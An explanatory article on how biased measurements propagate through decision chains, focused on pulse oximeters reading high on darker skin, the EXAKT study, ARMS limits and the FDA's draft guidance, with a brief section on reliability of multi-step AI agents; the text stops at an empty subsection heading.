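# How biased measurements pass into automated decisions: oximetry, kidney function, spirometry and AI agents

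## How a biased reading passes through a chain of decisions

Measurement bias is error that goes in the same direction each time. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy adds 20 grams to every weight, and weighing the flour ten times will not remove the error. Bias matters more when later steps use the measurement, as they usually do in hospitals, laboratories and computer systems. A nurse or a program compares the number with a limit, or puts it into a formula with other numbers, and passes on the result. The next step starts from that result, usually without any note of how wrong the original reading might have been.

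Metrology, the science of measurement, has long had rules for tracing an error through a formula. More recently, computer scientists have studied how unequal treatment builds up over a series of decisions. Both fields apply when a measurement is less accurate for some people than for others. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. For years, the usual formula for kidney function included a term for race. Lung specialists still disagree about which healthy population to compare breathing test results with. AI agents, programs in which a language model calls search engines, sensors and other software and acts on the results, have the same problem with a much wider range of inputs.

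### Bias, noise and the reference

Take a patient whose arterial blood is 91% saturated with oxygen. An oximeter might show 93, a minute later 90, then 94. Each reading is a sum:

reading = true value + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a measurement's error that varies at random from one reading to the next, and bias is the part that stays the same. If the noise in each reading is independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) √n times smaller than that of a single reading. Averaging four readings therefore halves the noise, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth, but the bias is unchanged.

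The standard treatment is *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (2008), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a group of international scientific and standards bodies. It uses the older terms random error and systematic error. For systematic error, it recommends measuring the effect and correcting the result for it. An effect nobody has noticed still adds to the error, but it cannot be corrected or included in the stated uncertainty. A device can therefore come with a correctly calculated margin of error and still be wrong by more than that margin for some of its users.

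JCGM also points out that a random error in one measurement can become a systematic error in the next measurement that takes the first as an input. If a technician calibrates a thermometer once, on a day when the reading happens to fall 0.2 degrees low, the calibration builds that error into every later temperature. Similarly, one noisy reading in a patient's file acts like a bias in every later step that uses it.

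Repeating a measurement cannot reveal its bias, because all the repeats share it. Detecting the bias requires a reference standard, a better measurement that people agree to treat as correct. For blood oxygen, the reference is a laboratory analysis of an arterial sample. The same distinction between repeats and references appears in nutrition research, where scientists have to rely on what people report eating. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* found that researchers usually use repeat questionnaires when they assume random error, and need a separate reference instrument when they assume systematic error. The review adds that the reference may be imperfect too.

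Bias can also differ between groups of people, and an average can easily hide the difference. If a device reads correctly for 80% of patients and 1.5 points high for the other 20%, its average bias is only 0.3 points, which looks harmless on a data sheet.

A test or rule that sorts people by whether they have a condition can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a person with the condition whom the test misses, and a false positive is a person without it whom the test flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom the test misses, so it does not count people without the condition.

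### Carrying an error through a formula

Each step in a chain takes the previous step's output as its input. How an error passes through a step depends on the step's slope, which is how much the output changes when the input rises by one unit. JCGM calls this slope the sensitivity coefficient. A step with slope c multiplies a small input error by c.

Most steps have several inputs. For an output y that depends on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with slopes c₁ and c₂, the first-order rules are:

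bias(y) ≈ c₁ · bias(x₁) + c₂ · bias(x₂)

variance(y) ≈ c₁² · variance(x₁) + c₂² · variance(x₂) + 2 · c₁ · c₂ · covariance(x₁, x₂)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Covariance measures how much the errors in the two inputs rise and fall together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the last term drops out. With more inputs, each pair adds its own covariance term. JCGM calls the variance rule the "law of propagation of uncertainty" and applies it to the uncertainty that remains after the known biases have been corrected. The bias rule applies the same approximation to a fixed offset. JCGM (2023), a newer introduction to the guide, still lists the law among its methods.

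JCGM illustrates this with the power a resistor gives off, which depends on the square of the voltage. A voltmeter that reads 1% high therefore gives a power about 2% too high. If the formula used the square root of the voltage instead, the result would be about 0.5% too high.

The slopes of the steps in a chain multiply. If three steps have slopes of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, their product is 0.6, so an error of 2 points at the start ends as 1.2 points. A step shrinks the error if its slope is below 1 and enlarges it if its slope is above 1, and enough steps with low slopes can make a bad reading nearly irrelevant. But a step that halves the error also halves the difference between a sick patient's value and a healthy one's, so on its own it leaves the error just as large relative to the difference it is meant to detect. Shrinking the error helps when the decision also uses other, sounder inputs,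 as in a risk score where oxygen saturation has a small weight beside age, pulse and blood tests.

The rules are approximations that assume each step is close to a straight line over the range of the error. Where the function curves, noise alone produces bias. If the true value of x is 10 and measurements of it have noise of standard deviation 2, the average of the squared measurements is 104, while the true square is 100. JCGM adds further terms to the variance rule for such cases, but no number of extra terms makes it work for a step whose output jumps.

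### A rule with a limit

When a rule has a cutoff, the decision changes abruptly as the reading crosses it. For example, a hospital might give extra oxygen when the reading is 92% or below. The earlier patient has a true saturation of 91%, and the noise in the reading follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points.

With no bias, the rule misses this patient whenever the noise adds more than 1 point, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. A bias of +1.5 points is smaller than the noise's standard deviation of 2 points, but it moves the centre of the readings to 92.5, above the limit, and nearly doubles the false negative rate to 60%.

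Averaging four readings reduces the noise to 1 point. Misses fall to 16% for the patient whose readings are unbiased, but rise to 69% for the patient whose readings run 1.5 points high, because noise now less often pushes that patient's result low enough to trigger treatment.

| Readings averaged | Missed, no bias | Missed, bias of +1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 60% |
| 4 | 16% | 69% |
| 16 | 2% | 84% |

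When the bias is exactly 1 point, the distance between the true value and the limit, the readings centre on the limit and the rule misses half of such patients, however many readings are averaged. Averaging more readings helps if the bias is smaller, but makes the wrong decision more consistent if it is larger.

The same bias rarely changes decisions about patients far from the limit. At a true saturation of 85%, readings that run 1.5 points high lead to a miss about 3 times in 1,000. A study that reports only the average error over all patients can therefore understate the effect on decisions, because the bias mainly harms people near the limit.

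Upward bias also has the benefit of reducing false alarms, which makes the error harder to notice. Someone with a true saturation of 95% has a 7% chance of a false alarm from one unbiased reading, but with the bias of +1.5 points the chance is about 1%. Staff who see fewer false alarms may well think the device is working properly.

The hospital could raise the limit by 1.5 points, to 93.5%, which would restore the original 31% miss rate for patients whose readings run high. But for a patient at 95% whose readings are unbiased, it would raise the chance of a false alarm from 7% to 23%. Engineers face the same trade-off when they test products against a specification. The standards bodies ISO and IEC (2012) describe how to set acceptance limits that balance the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. A limit that strikes this balance for one size of bias gives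 a different balance for a group with another size of bias.

### Four ways an error grows

Measurement errors grow most clearly at the cutoff of a yes-or-no rule, where half a point can change what happens to the patient. Away from the cutoff, a small error has no effect on the decision, because readings of 85 and 86, for example, lead to the same action. Errors also grow when one reading is used for several inputs, when readings are used as data to build a model, and when a reading determines who gets another test.

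When a chain **reuses** a reading, the covariance term matters because the errors are correlated. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors, all calibrated against one standard resistor whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they make 10,000 ohms. Treating their errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms, but the correct figure is 1 ohm because any error in the standard shifts all ten together. A medical score likewise repeats the error in a saturation reading if it counts the reading directly, again inside a ratio, and again through a label such as "respiratory failure". A doctor also treats related errors as independent when taking agreement between three numbers as confirmation, if all three came from one sensor.

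An error shared by two readings can also cancel out. The covariance term is negative when the two slopes have opposite signs, as they do in a subtraction. An oximeter that always reads 1.5 points high will show a fall from 96 to 91 as a fall from 97.5 to 92.5, which is still 5 points. A rule that responds to the change in saturation is therefore unaffected by the bias, as long as the bias does not vary with saturation.

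**Training data** is the slowest route, and the hardest to trace afterwards. Many formulas and prediction models come from regression, the fitting of a line or curve to past cases, and noise in the input flattens the line. Suppose the outcome truly rises by β for each unit of x, but the data contain only noisy readings of x. The fitted slope will be, on average:

fitted slope = β × variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of noise)

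Random noise in a measurement flattens the slope fitted to it, which statisticians call attenuation or regression dilution. If true saturations vary between patients with a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the true variance is 16 out of a total of 20, and the fitted slope is 80% of the true one. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, estimated the correction factor, the number by which to multiply the fitted slope, from about 20,000 people whom the UK Biobank health study had measured twice. It was 1.08 for body mass index, 1.28 for the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, and 1.55 for a single reading of systolic blood pressure. A study using one blood pressure reading would therefore find about 65% of the true slope. The visits were on average more than four years apart, so some of the apparent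 noise is real change in people's health. The correction also holds only for the simple case of one noisy input. With several, as Morgan and colleagues note, the error can enlarge a coefficient instead.

A constant bias shifts the line's intercept but not its slope, so retraining can absorb it. If every oximeter in the training data reads 1.5 points high and patients get into trouble below a true saturation of 92%, the model will learn that trouble begins below a reading of 93.5%, and its predictions will be as good as they would be with unbiased readings. This works only if the outcome comes from somewhere other than the oximeter, since a model trained to predict low oximeter readings learns the bias too. The devices must also stay the same. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) warn in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* that a prediction model can perform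 worse on new patients when clinics measure its inputs differently from the way its developers did, for instance with tests from another manufacturer.

A model cannot fully correct a bias that differs between groups if it has no input that separates them. Suppose saturation readings run 1.5 points high for one patient in five and are correct for the rest, and both groups have the same spread of true saturations. A reading of 92 then corresponds to a true 92 in roughly four cases out of five and to 90.5 in the fifth. The best single correction is to subtract the average error, 0.3 points. This leaves the model's implied saturation 0.3 points too low for the majority and 1.2 points too high for the minority. More data would make the estimate of the average error more precise but would not reduce the 1.2-point error. Adding the group as an input helps only to the extent that the group label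 tracks the physical cause of the error, and people with the same label can differ considerably in that cause.

Training can produce unequal errors even when the readings were equally good for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) proves that adding the same amount of noise to every person's data makes a model's errors differ between groups whose true values have different distributions, even with unlimited data. On three real datasets, noise widened the gap in errors where the groups differed and did not change it where they were similar. Part of the reason is that noise flattens the slope, which pulls every estimate toward the overall average. With the slope at 80% of its true value, a group whose true average lies 4 points below the overall average gets estimates that are, on average, 0.8 points too high.

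A biased reading also affects **who gets checked again**, which hides part of the bias. Suppose the hospital takes an arterial blood sample only when the oximeter shows 92% or below, and consider patients whose true saturation is 91%. In a group whose readings run 1.5 points high on average, 40% get the blood test. Random error happened to lower their readings, which average 90.6%, so an auditor who compares those readings with the blood results will conclude that the oximeter reads 0.4 points too low. In a group with unbiased readings, 69% get the test, and the same comparison makes the oximeter appear to read 1 point too low. The real gap of 1.5 points between the groups therefore appears as 0.6 in the hospital's records, because patients with readings above 92% never had the blood test.

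Checking each step separately is not enough to make a chain of decisions fair. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove that classifiers which each meet individual fairness, the requirement that people who are alike for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each outcome, can break it when combined. They also show that a common test for groups, equal average chances, fails under repetition. In one of their examples, every member of group B has a 75% chance of a positive result, while half of group A have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to get one, so both groups average 75%. If everybody gets two tries and needs only one success, the average rises to 94% for group B but only 88% for group A. The example concerns applications, but the same arithmetic applies to two rounds of screening that each look even, if passing either one is enough. Dwork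 and Ilvento also found that carefully combining parts that look unfair can produce a fair system.

Bias does more harm when people drop out between steps. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that picks a team and later promotes the best performer on it. Each choice can be fair by its own test, yet if the company keeps placing minority candidates beside stronger colleagues, those candidates will seldom be promoted. Dwork and colleagues prove that the unfairness of even a two-stage process has no upper limit, and checking each stage separately does not detect it. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) had raised the question of whether a later decision can correct unfairness from an earlier one. In the hospital example, it can do so only for patients who are still in the series, so even a perfect blood test does not help the 60% of patients who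 never reach it.

### Counting steps

A popular way to reason about long chains ignores all this and counts steps. If each of N steps is correct with probability p, the steps fail independently, and the final answer is right only when every step is, then:

probability that the chain is correct = pᴺ

If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula and its assumptions for language models that reason in steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that even at 99% per step, the chance of a run without errors falls below one half at 69 steps. The second paper treats this result only as a baseline because an agent may recover from a mistake and the steps may depend on one another.

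Shared errors are the usual reason that they do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a small counterexample. Two steps each succeed half the time, which suggests a quarter for both together. If one coin decides both steps, so that heads makes both succeed, the true figure is a half. If heads makes one succeed and the other fail, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact formula is:

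probability that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When success at one step is positively correlated with success at the others, the chance of getting every step right is higher than the product of the individual success rates. Tests of AI agents show the same effect on a larger scale. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models carry out sequences of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If the steps were independent, it would pass about 35% of the 20-request chains, but it passed 72.7%. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, which did not re-check every intermediate step. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early part of a sequence tends to handle the later part too.

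A high overall success rate can hide the harm a biased measurement does to the people it misreads. Suppose ten steps all depend on one reading, and nine people out of ten get the right result at every step. For the tenth, whose reading is biased, each step works half the time. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but 90% of people come through all ten steps correctly, instead of the 60% the formula predicted. All the failures fall on the people with biased readings, who each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all ten steps correctly.

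A biased reading weakens backup checks most. If three independent checks each miss 5% of errors, all three will miss about one error in 8,000. If they all use the same wrong reading and fail together, they will miss one in 20.

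## Home pulse oximeters and a fixed alarm level

During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave fingertip pulse oximeters to people who were ill at home, in a scheme called COVID Oximetry @home. NHS England's instructions told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department if it was 92% or below. Patients had no way to check the readings from these cheap devices against a blood sample.

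Doctors call the clip's estimate SpO2. The reference value is SaO2, which a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter measures in arterial blood. An oximeter's error is SpO2 minus SaO2, so a positive bias means that the device makes patients look better oxygenated than they are.

### From light to a percentage

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour when it binds oxygen. Without oxygen it absorbs much more red light, and with oxygen it absorbs somewhat more infrared. An oximeter shines both kinds of light into the finger, usually at wavelengths of 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures what comes out. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light dims slightly with every pulse. For each colour the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then it takes the ratio of the two results:

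R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

R rises as oxygen saturation falls. The device converts R to a percentage with a calibration curve, which the manufacturer fits beforehand using data from volunteers who breathe gas with less and less oxygen while a laboratory analyses their arterial blood. A common textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and an R of 0.8 gives 90%. With a slope of 25, an error of just 0.06 in R moves the displayed saturation by 1.5 points.

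Dividing by the steady part should cancel whatever does not pulse, including the nail, bone and skin. Melanin, the pigment of the outer skin, does not pulse either, and it would drop out of R if each of the oximeter's light sources emitted a single wavelength. But each emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that reaches the blood is therefore shifted toward longer wavelengths, where oxygen-poor hemoglobin absorbs less, so the red signal responds more weakly to a drop in oxygen. Pigmented skin probably also scatters more light, mostly in the red.

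Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, tested this on live Hampshire pigs, which have patches of dark and light skin, so sensors on both could track the same animal's blood over a wide range of saturations. Under pigmented skin, red light absorption and R both changed less as the oxygen level changed. If R rises too little as a patient's oxygen falls, the calibration curve gives too high a percentage, and the error grows as oxygen falls further. The experiment supports pigment itself as a cause, separate from other differences between groups of patients. It doesn't show how large the error is in people, because Putcha and colleagues built their own sensor, which measured reflected light, while most finger clips measure light that has passed through the finger. Commercial devices also differ in their light sources,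 signal processing and calibration curves.

### A finding in hospital records

Researchers first reported racial bias in pulse oximeters nearly 40 years ago, according to an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues summarized in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The problem drew little attention outside anesthesia until December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They used hospital records to compare oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which most doctors find reassuring, with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes. In a Michigan hospital, arterial oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In records from a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

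These percentages are the share of patients with reassuring readings who had low oxygen. They depend partly on how common low oxygen is in each group, so they are not false negative rates. The records also have weaknesses, listed in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues, 2024). The reading and the blood sample may be minutes apart. Hospitals are inconsistent about whether SaO2 counts all hemoglobin or only the hemoglobin able to carry oxygen. Above all, a patient's self-reported race is a poor stand-in for the colour of the skin under the sensor.

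### The EXAKT study

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) deals with most of these weaknesses and tests the home devices used in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for the study, known as EXAKT, after the NHS raised concerns about the devices.

Between June 2022 and August 2024, the team recruited 903 adults on mechanical ventilators in 24 English intensive care units. Such patients have a tube in an artery for regular blood samples, so the researchers could get reference values without extra needles. Just before a routine sample, staff put two of the study's oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and took the blood. The team randomly assigned two of the five models to each unit, and later moved devices around to keep the numbers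 up. Over 24 hours per patient, this produced 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 values. Doctors continued to use the unit's own monitors, not the study devices, to guide care.

For skin tone, the team used a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures reflected light, at four spots on the back of the hand. Two of its outputs are lightness, L*, and yellowness, b*. Together they give the individual typology angle (ITA):

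ITA = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*), in degrees

Light skin has a large positive angle and dark skin a negative one. Martin and colleagues oversampled people with darker skin and ended with 150 patients in the darkest category and 111 in the two lightest. They mainly compare a patient at 46°, the middle of the light group, with one at −44°, the middle of the dark group.

All five devices gave higher readings for darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points at any given SaO2, depending on the model. They also read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. The upward shift therefore made the oximeters more accurate for darker skin than for lighter skin in well-oxygenated patients, but less accurate below a saturation that differed by device.

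With fixed alarm levels, these small differences led to large differences in how often the devices missed low oxygen. Martin and colleagues calculated how often each device read above 94% when SaO2 was 92% or lower. Under the home scheme, a reading above 94% would not have prompted a call for help. The false negative rate across the five devices ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. On every device the rate for darker skin was at least 2.3 times the rate for lighter skin, and on one it was 7.1 times. False positives became rarer as skin got darker.

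Of the 891 blood samples with oxygen at 92% or below, 796 were between 88% and 92%, close enough to the limit that a difference of about a point decides whether the device shows 94 or 95. The scheme left a margin by having patients call for help at a reading of 94%, above the true level of 92% it was meant to catch. This margin covered most of the error on the better devices, but not on the worst one, where the miss rate rose from 26.9% for lighter skin to 62.2% for darker skin. If the errors follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.93 standard deviations would produce that difference. The same shift on a device that misses only 1.2% of cases would raise the rate to about 9%, so the same bias causes many more missed cases on a device that already reads high.

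The choice of device therefore mattered at least as much as skin tone. A light-skinned patient with the worst oximeter was more likely to get false reassurance than a dark-skinned patient with the best one (26.9% against 7.6%). Patients who received an oximeter from the NHS could not choose the model.

A higher alarm level for darker skin would only partly fix this. Martin and colleagues also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a patient with low oxygen gets a lower reading than a patient without it. This tended to fall with darker skin. Changing the alarm level doesn't affect that figure, so the readings themselves separate the two groups less well. A weaker response to oxygen, like the one in the pig experiment, would have this effect. Martin and colleagues repeat the advice to watch the trend instead of a single reading, but comparing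 two readings removes only a constant bias. These devices read too low when oxygen is high and too high when it is low, so a real fall in oxygen looks smaller on the display.

The main doubt about EXAKT is how well its results apply to people at home. Ventilated patients often have poor circulation in the fingers, which can enlarge the effect of skin tone, while covid patients at home usually do not. The researchers chose the intensive care unit because low saturations and arterial lines occur together there, but only 95 samples were below 88%, so their estimates for severe hypoxemia (very low blood oxygen) are imprecise. They also measured skin tone on the back of the hand, which may differ slightly from the fingertip. They tested five low-cost models, so the results are weak evidence about hospital monitors.

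### Why the approval figure does not show it

Regulators and manufacturers judge an oximeter by its accuracy root mean square, or ARMS. The tester takes the error of every pair, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root:

ARMS = √(average of (SpO2 − SaO2)²)

This equals √(bias² + noise²), where noise is the standard deviation of the errors around their mean. Because both terms are squared and noise is usually larger, a moderate bias raises ARMS only slightly. For example, a device with noise of 2.5 points has an ARMS of 2.5% with no bias and 2.9% with a bias of 1.5 points, still within the 3% that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended since 2013.

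Squaring the errors also removes their sign. Suppose the device reads 0.75 points low on average for one group and 0.75 points high for another. ARMS is 2.6% in both groups, so a table of accuracy by skin tone would show no difference. But if a patient's true saturation is 91% and the alarm is set at 92%, the chance of a miss is 24% in the first group and 46% in the second.

Real devices behave much like this. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) compared three oximeters with arterial blood in 100 patients and found ARMS values of 2.91%, 3.36% and 3.61%. The third device read 1.45 points high on average. Removing that bias would lower its ARMS only to about 3.3%, because the rest of its error is noise. In EXAKT, too, ARMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, even though the same devices' miss rates more than doubled.

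A very low ARMS leaves little room for bias, but it is an average over everyone in the test, so it can hide bias that affects only some of them. If the noise is 1.5 points, and the device is unbiased for three quarters of the volunteers and reads 1.1 points high for the rest, its ARMS is 1.6%. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) gives the same figure, describing the new sensor as accurate to 1.6% ARMS "across diverse skin tones". The sensor may well be equally accurate for everyone, but a single ARMS cannot establish that.

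### Studies that found something else

The results of EquiOx, a study of 631 critically ill adults, seem contradictory at first. ConsultantLive's *Skin Pigmentation May Impact Capability of Pulse Oximeters*, which covers the results from a 2025 cardiology conference, reports that the oximeters read too low on average, but by less in patients with dark skin. The average reading was therefore closer to the true value for patients with darker skin.

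EXAKT would also lead one to expect this. Most intensive care patients on oxygen have high saturations (the median in EXAKT was 96%), and the home devices also read low at those levels. An average over all readings therefore mostly reflects patients in no danger. The two studies agree on the direction of the difference, which is what matters at an alarm level, because a device that reads 1 point low for one patient and correctly for another warns the first patient earlier. EquiOx also found that readings above the true value were more common in patients with darker skin, according to the American College of Cardiology (2025). Carolyn Hendrickson, who presented the results, called for more observations at low saturations.

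She also pointed out that oximeter readings were much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers on whom manufacturers test the devices. MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* reports her warning that a small difference in ARMS can accompany a large difference in performance.

Some studies found little or no effect. Martin and colleagues cite two of the largest earlier prospective comparisons of oximeters with arterial blood. Ebmeier and colleagues (2018) found more bias in darker skin among 394 intensive care patients, while Pilcher and colleagues (2020) found that skin tone made no difference among 400 hospital inpatients and outpatients in Australia and New Zealand. More recently, the INSPIRE study tested Masimo's SET sensors, a common hospital brand, in two intensive care units in South Carolina. Medical Economics (2025) reports an ARMS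 of 1.47%, less than half the FDA's limit, and the investigators concluded that the sensor seemed accurate on all skin tones.

Like EXAKT, INSPIRE has the advantage of measuring skin colour with an instrument. But RT Magazine reports only 84 blood samples from 50 patients, out of a planned 502. If low saturations were as common as in EXAKT, about 13 of those samples would have been at 92% or below, split between two skin tone groups. That is too few to estimate a miss rate, and Sleep Review quotes the investigators as calling the result "not yet definitive".

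Three differences between the studies probably account for most of the disagreement. One is the device. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, a laboratory comparison of 34 oximeters, found a more positive bias in darker skin across the range from 70% to 100% in 11 of them. The pattern is common but far from universal, so a study of one good sensor can accurately report no problem. A device's price does not show whether it has this bias. Martin and colleagues cite a small study by Fawzy and colleagues (2024) in which an oximeter that the FDA had cleared for critical care considerably overestimated oxygen in patients with darker skin. That study used 350 pairs of readings from 12 patients.

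Patients also differ in blood flow to the finger, which varies with blood pressure, temperature and drugs that narrow the vessels. A weak pulse gives the device less signal. Gudelunas and colleagues studied skin pigment and blood flow together in 146 healthy volunteers, 43 of them with dark skin. They used 9,763 matched readings and two oximeters that are common in hospitals. Martin and colleagues conclude from this study that poor circulation makes the skin-tone bias worse. If so, a sample of outpatients with warm hands and normal oxygen would show little of the bias, and Pilcher's study included outpatients.

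How researchers recorded skin tone probably matters too. Ebmeier and Pilcher both relied on subjective judgments of colour, and many other studies used race or ethnicity. These crude measures add noise, so studies that rely on them should tend to understate the effect of pigment, and some will miss it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Ebmeier and colleagues found the effect with a subjective scale.

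On present evidence, many oximeters read higher on darker skin, by an amount that depends on the model and grows as oxygen saturation falls. The evidence does not provide a correction factor, and Martin and colleagues declined to propose one because the error varies with the device, skin tone and saturation.

### Passing or failing by choice of volunteers

Some of the variation comes from the tests that manufacturers must pass. The international ISO standard for oximeters requires observations from only 10 people, has no requirement on skin tone and relies on ARMS alone, as Martin and colleagues note. ISO is revising it. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended but did not require that manufacturers include people with a range of skin tones. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched the public summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries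 since 2016 contained at least one of the terms, up from 4.1% before the guidance, according to Sleep Review. Companies may have tested more widely than their summaries record, but buyers cannot know whether they did.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* put its 34 oximeters through the old and the expected new rules, with groups of 24 volunteers:

| Rule | Devices that passed, of 34 |
|---|---|
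| ISO 2017: ARMS of 4% or less | 28 |
| FDA 2013: ARMS of 3% or less | 22 |
| Expected ISO revision: ARMS and a limit on the difference between skin tones | 21 |
| Expected FDA revision | 1 |

The researchers then simulated choosing the volunteers many times. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group.

This happens because repeated readings do not average out differences between people. If a laboratory takes 20 readings from each of 24 people, it has 480 pairs, but each person's bias affects all 20 of their readings, so for comparing groups the sample size is closer to 24 than to 480. Suppose that personal biases have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that the volunteers fall into three groups of eight. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is then about ±1.5 points. A manufacturer who has to show with 95% confidence that the difference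 is smaller than 1.5 points would almost always fail, even with a device whose average bias is the same for all skin tones. With 50 people in each group, the margin shrinks to ±0.6, and the same device would nearly always pass.

So the small groups partly explain why only one device passed under the expected FDA rules, and more devices did pass with larger groups. The 18 devices with unstable results are more troubling for the earlier rules, which let a company test a small group once and submit the result.

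### What the FDA has proposed

The FDA warned patients and doctors in February 2021 that skin pigmentation, poor circulation and other factors can affect oximeter readings. It then commissioned clinical studies, consulted two panels of outside experts and published a discussion paper. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), that would replace its 2013 guidance. Like all FDA guidance, it makes nonbinding recommendations.

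The draft calls for manufacturers to run a laboratory study in which 150 or more healthy adults breathe less and less oxygen, with at least 3,000 pairs of readings spread between 70% and 100% SaO2. Staff would compare each volunteer's forehead with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and measure ITA with an instrument on the forehead and where the sensor sits. At least a quarter of the volunteers must come from each of three groups: the lightest four shades, the middle three and the darkest three. In the darkest group, at least half must have an ITA of −50° or lower, so a company can't fill the group with people at its lighter edge.

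A device would have to meet three criteria, each with statistical significance:

- ARMS below 3% over all volunteers.
- A difference in bias between any two of the three shade groups below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.
- The same two limits for the difference in bias across 100 degrees of ITA at the sensor.

The 2022 outside panel had proposed a stricter ARMS limit, but the draft keeps it at 3%. The main change is in the second and third criteria, which compare bias between skin tones and distinguish readings that are too high from those that are too low.

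Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit is too generous because it is at the upper end of the differences they measured in the home devices. A model with a shift of 0.6 points could pass easily, and in EXAKT even the least affected device missed low oxygen more than twice as often in people with darker skin. A limit on bias controls missed cases only indirectly, since the false negative rate also depends on the noise and on how high the device reads overall. Manufacturers could also report the false negative rate at common alarm levels, but the draft's criteria do not include it.

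Testing on healthy volunteers is a second weakness, since readings were much less certain in EquiOx's patients. Researchers use healthy volunteers because they can lower a healthy person's oxygen to 70% under supervision, which they would never do to a sick person. The draft handles weak circulation mainly through bench tests with a simulator.

The FDA proposes a prominent statement on the package of any oximeter whose maker has shown comparable performance across skin tones, and it plans to keep a public list of these devices. The instructions should warn that pigmentation may affect readings, especially when oxygen is very low, and that a trend may be more meaningful than a single number. Prescription devices would carry tables of bias by skin tone group. For both prescription and home devices, the FDA also recommends a graph that shows the range of possible true saturations for each displayed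 value. A home user who reads 95% could see from the graph how low the true saturation might be, which can't be learned from any of the older accuracy figures.

The FDA asks manufacturers of oximeters already on sale only to collect the data and submit it, and offers to review these submissions within 30 days if the device has not changed. The draft does not cover oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, and the FDA does not review them before sale. Many people who buy a fingertip clip for home use may get one of these.

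The FDA has been slow to finalize its oximeter guidance. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed it on a list of documents under construction, below two lists of priorities. The agency published its plans for fiscal 2027 in October 2026 and accepted comments on them until November 30. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, finalizing the oximeter guidance is now a second-tier priority, while guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots is in the first tier.

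Manufacturers have meanwhile started to compete on giving consistent readings across skin tones. Philips has its sensor, and Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for a new signal processor designed to make its Nellcor oximeters more consistent. But hospitals replace monitors slowly, and the clips that the NHS handed out in the pandemic came with the same two alarm levels for everyone.

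## Care after the reading: emergency rooms, ventilation and sleep apnea scores

Besides reading an oximeter, hospital staff can see that a patient is breathless, count breaths and send blood to the laboratory, so they could notice that a reading is too high and treat the patient anyway. Several research groups have searched medical records to find out whether they do. The records give a patient's race but hardly ever their skin tone, so the comparisons are cruder than those in EXAKT.

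### Equal readings, unequal care

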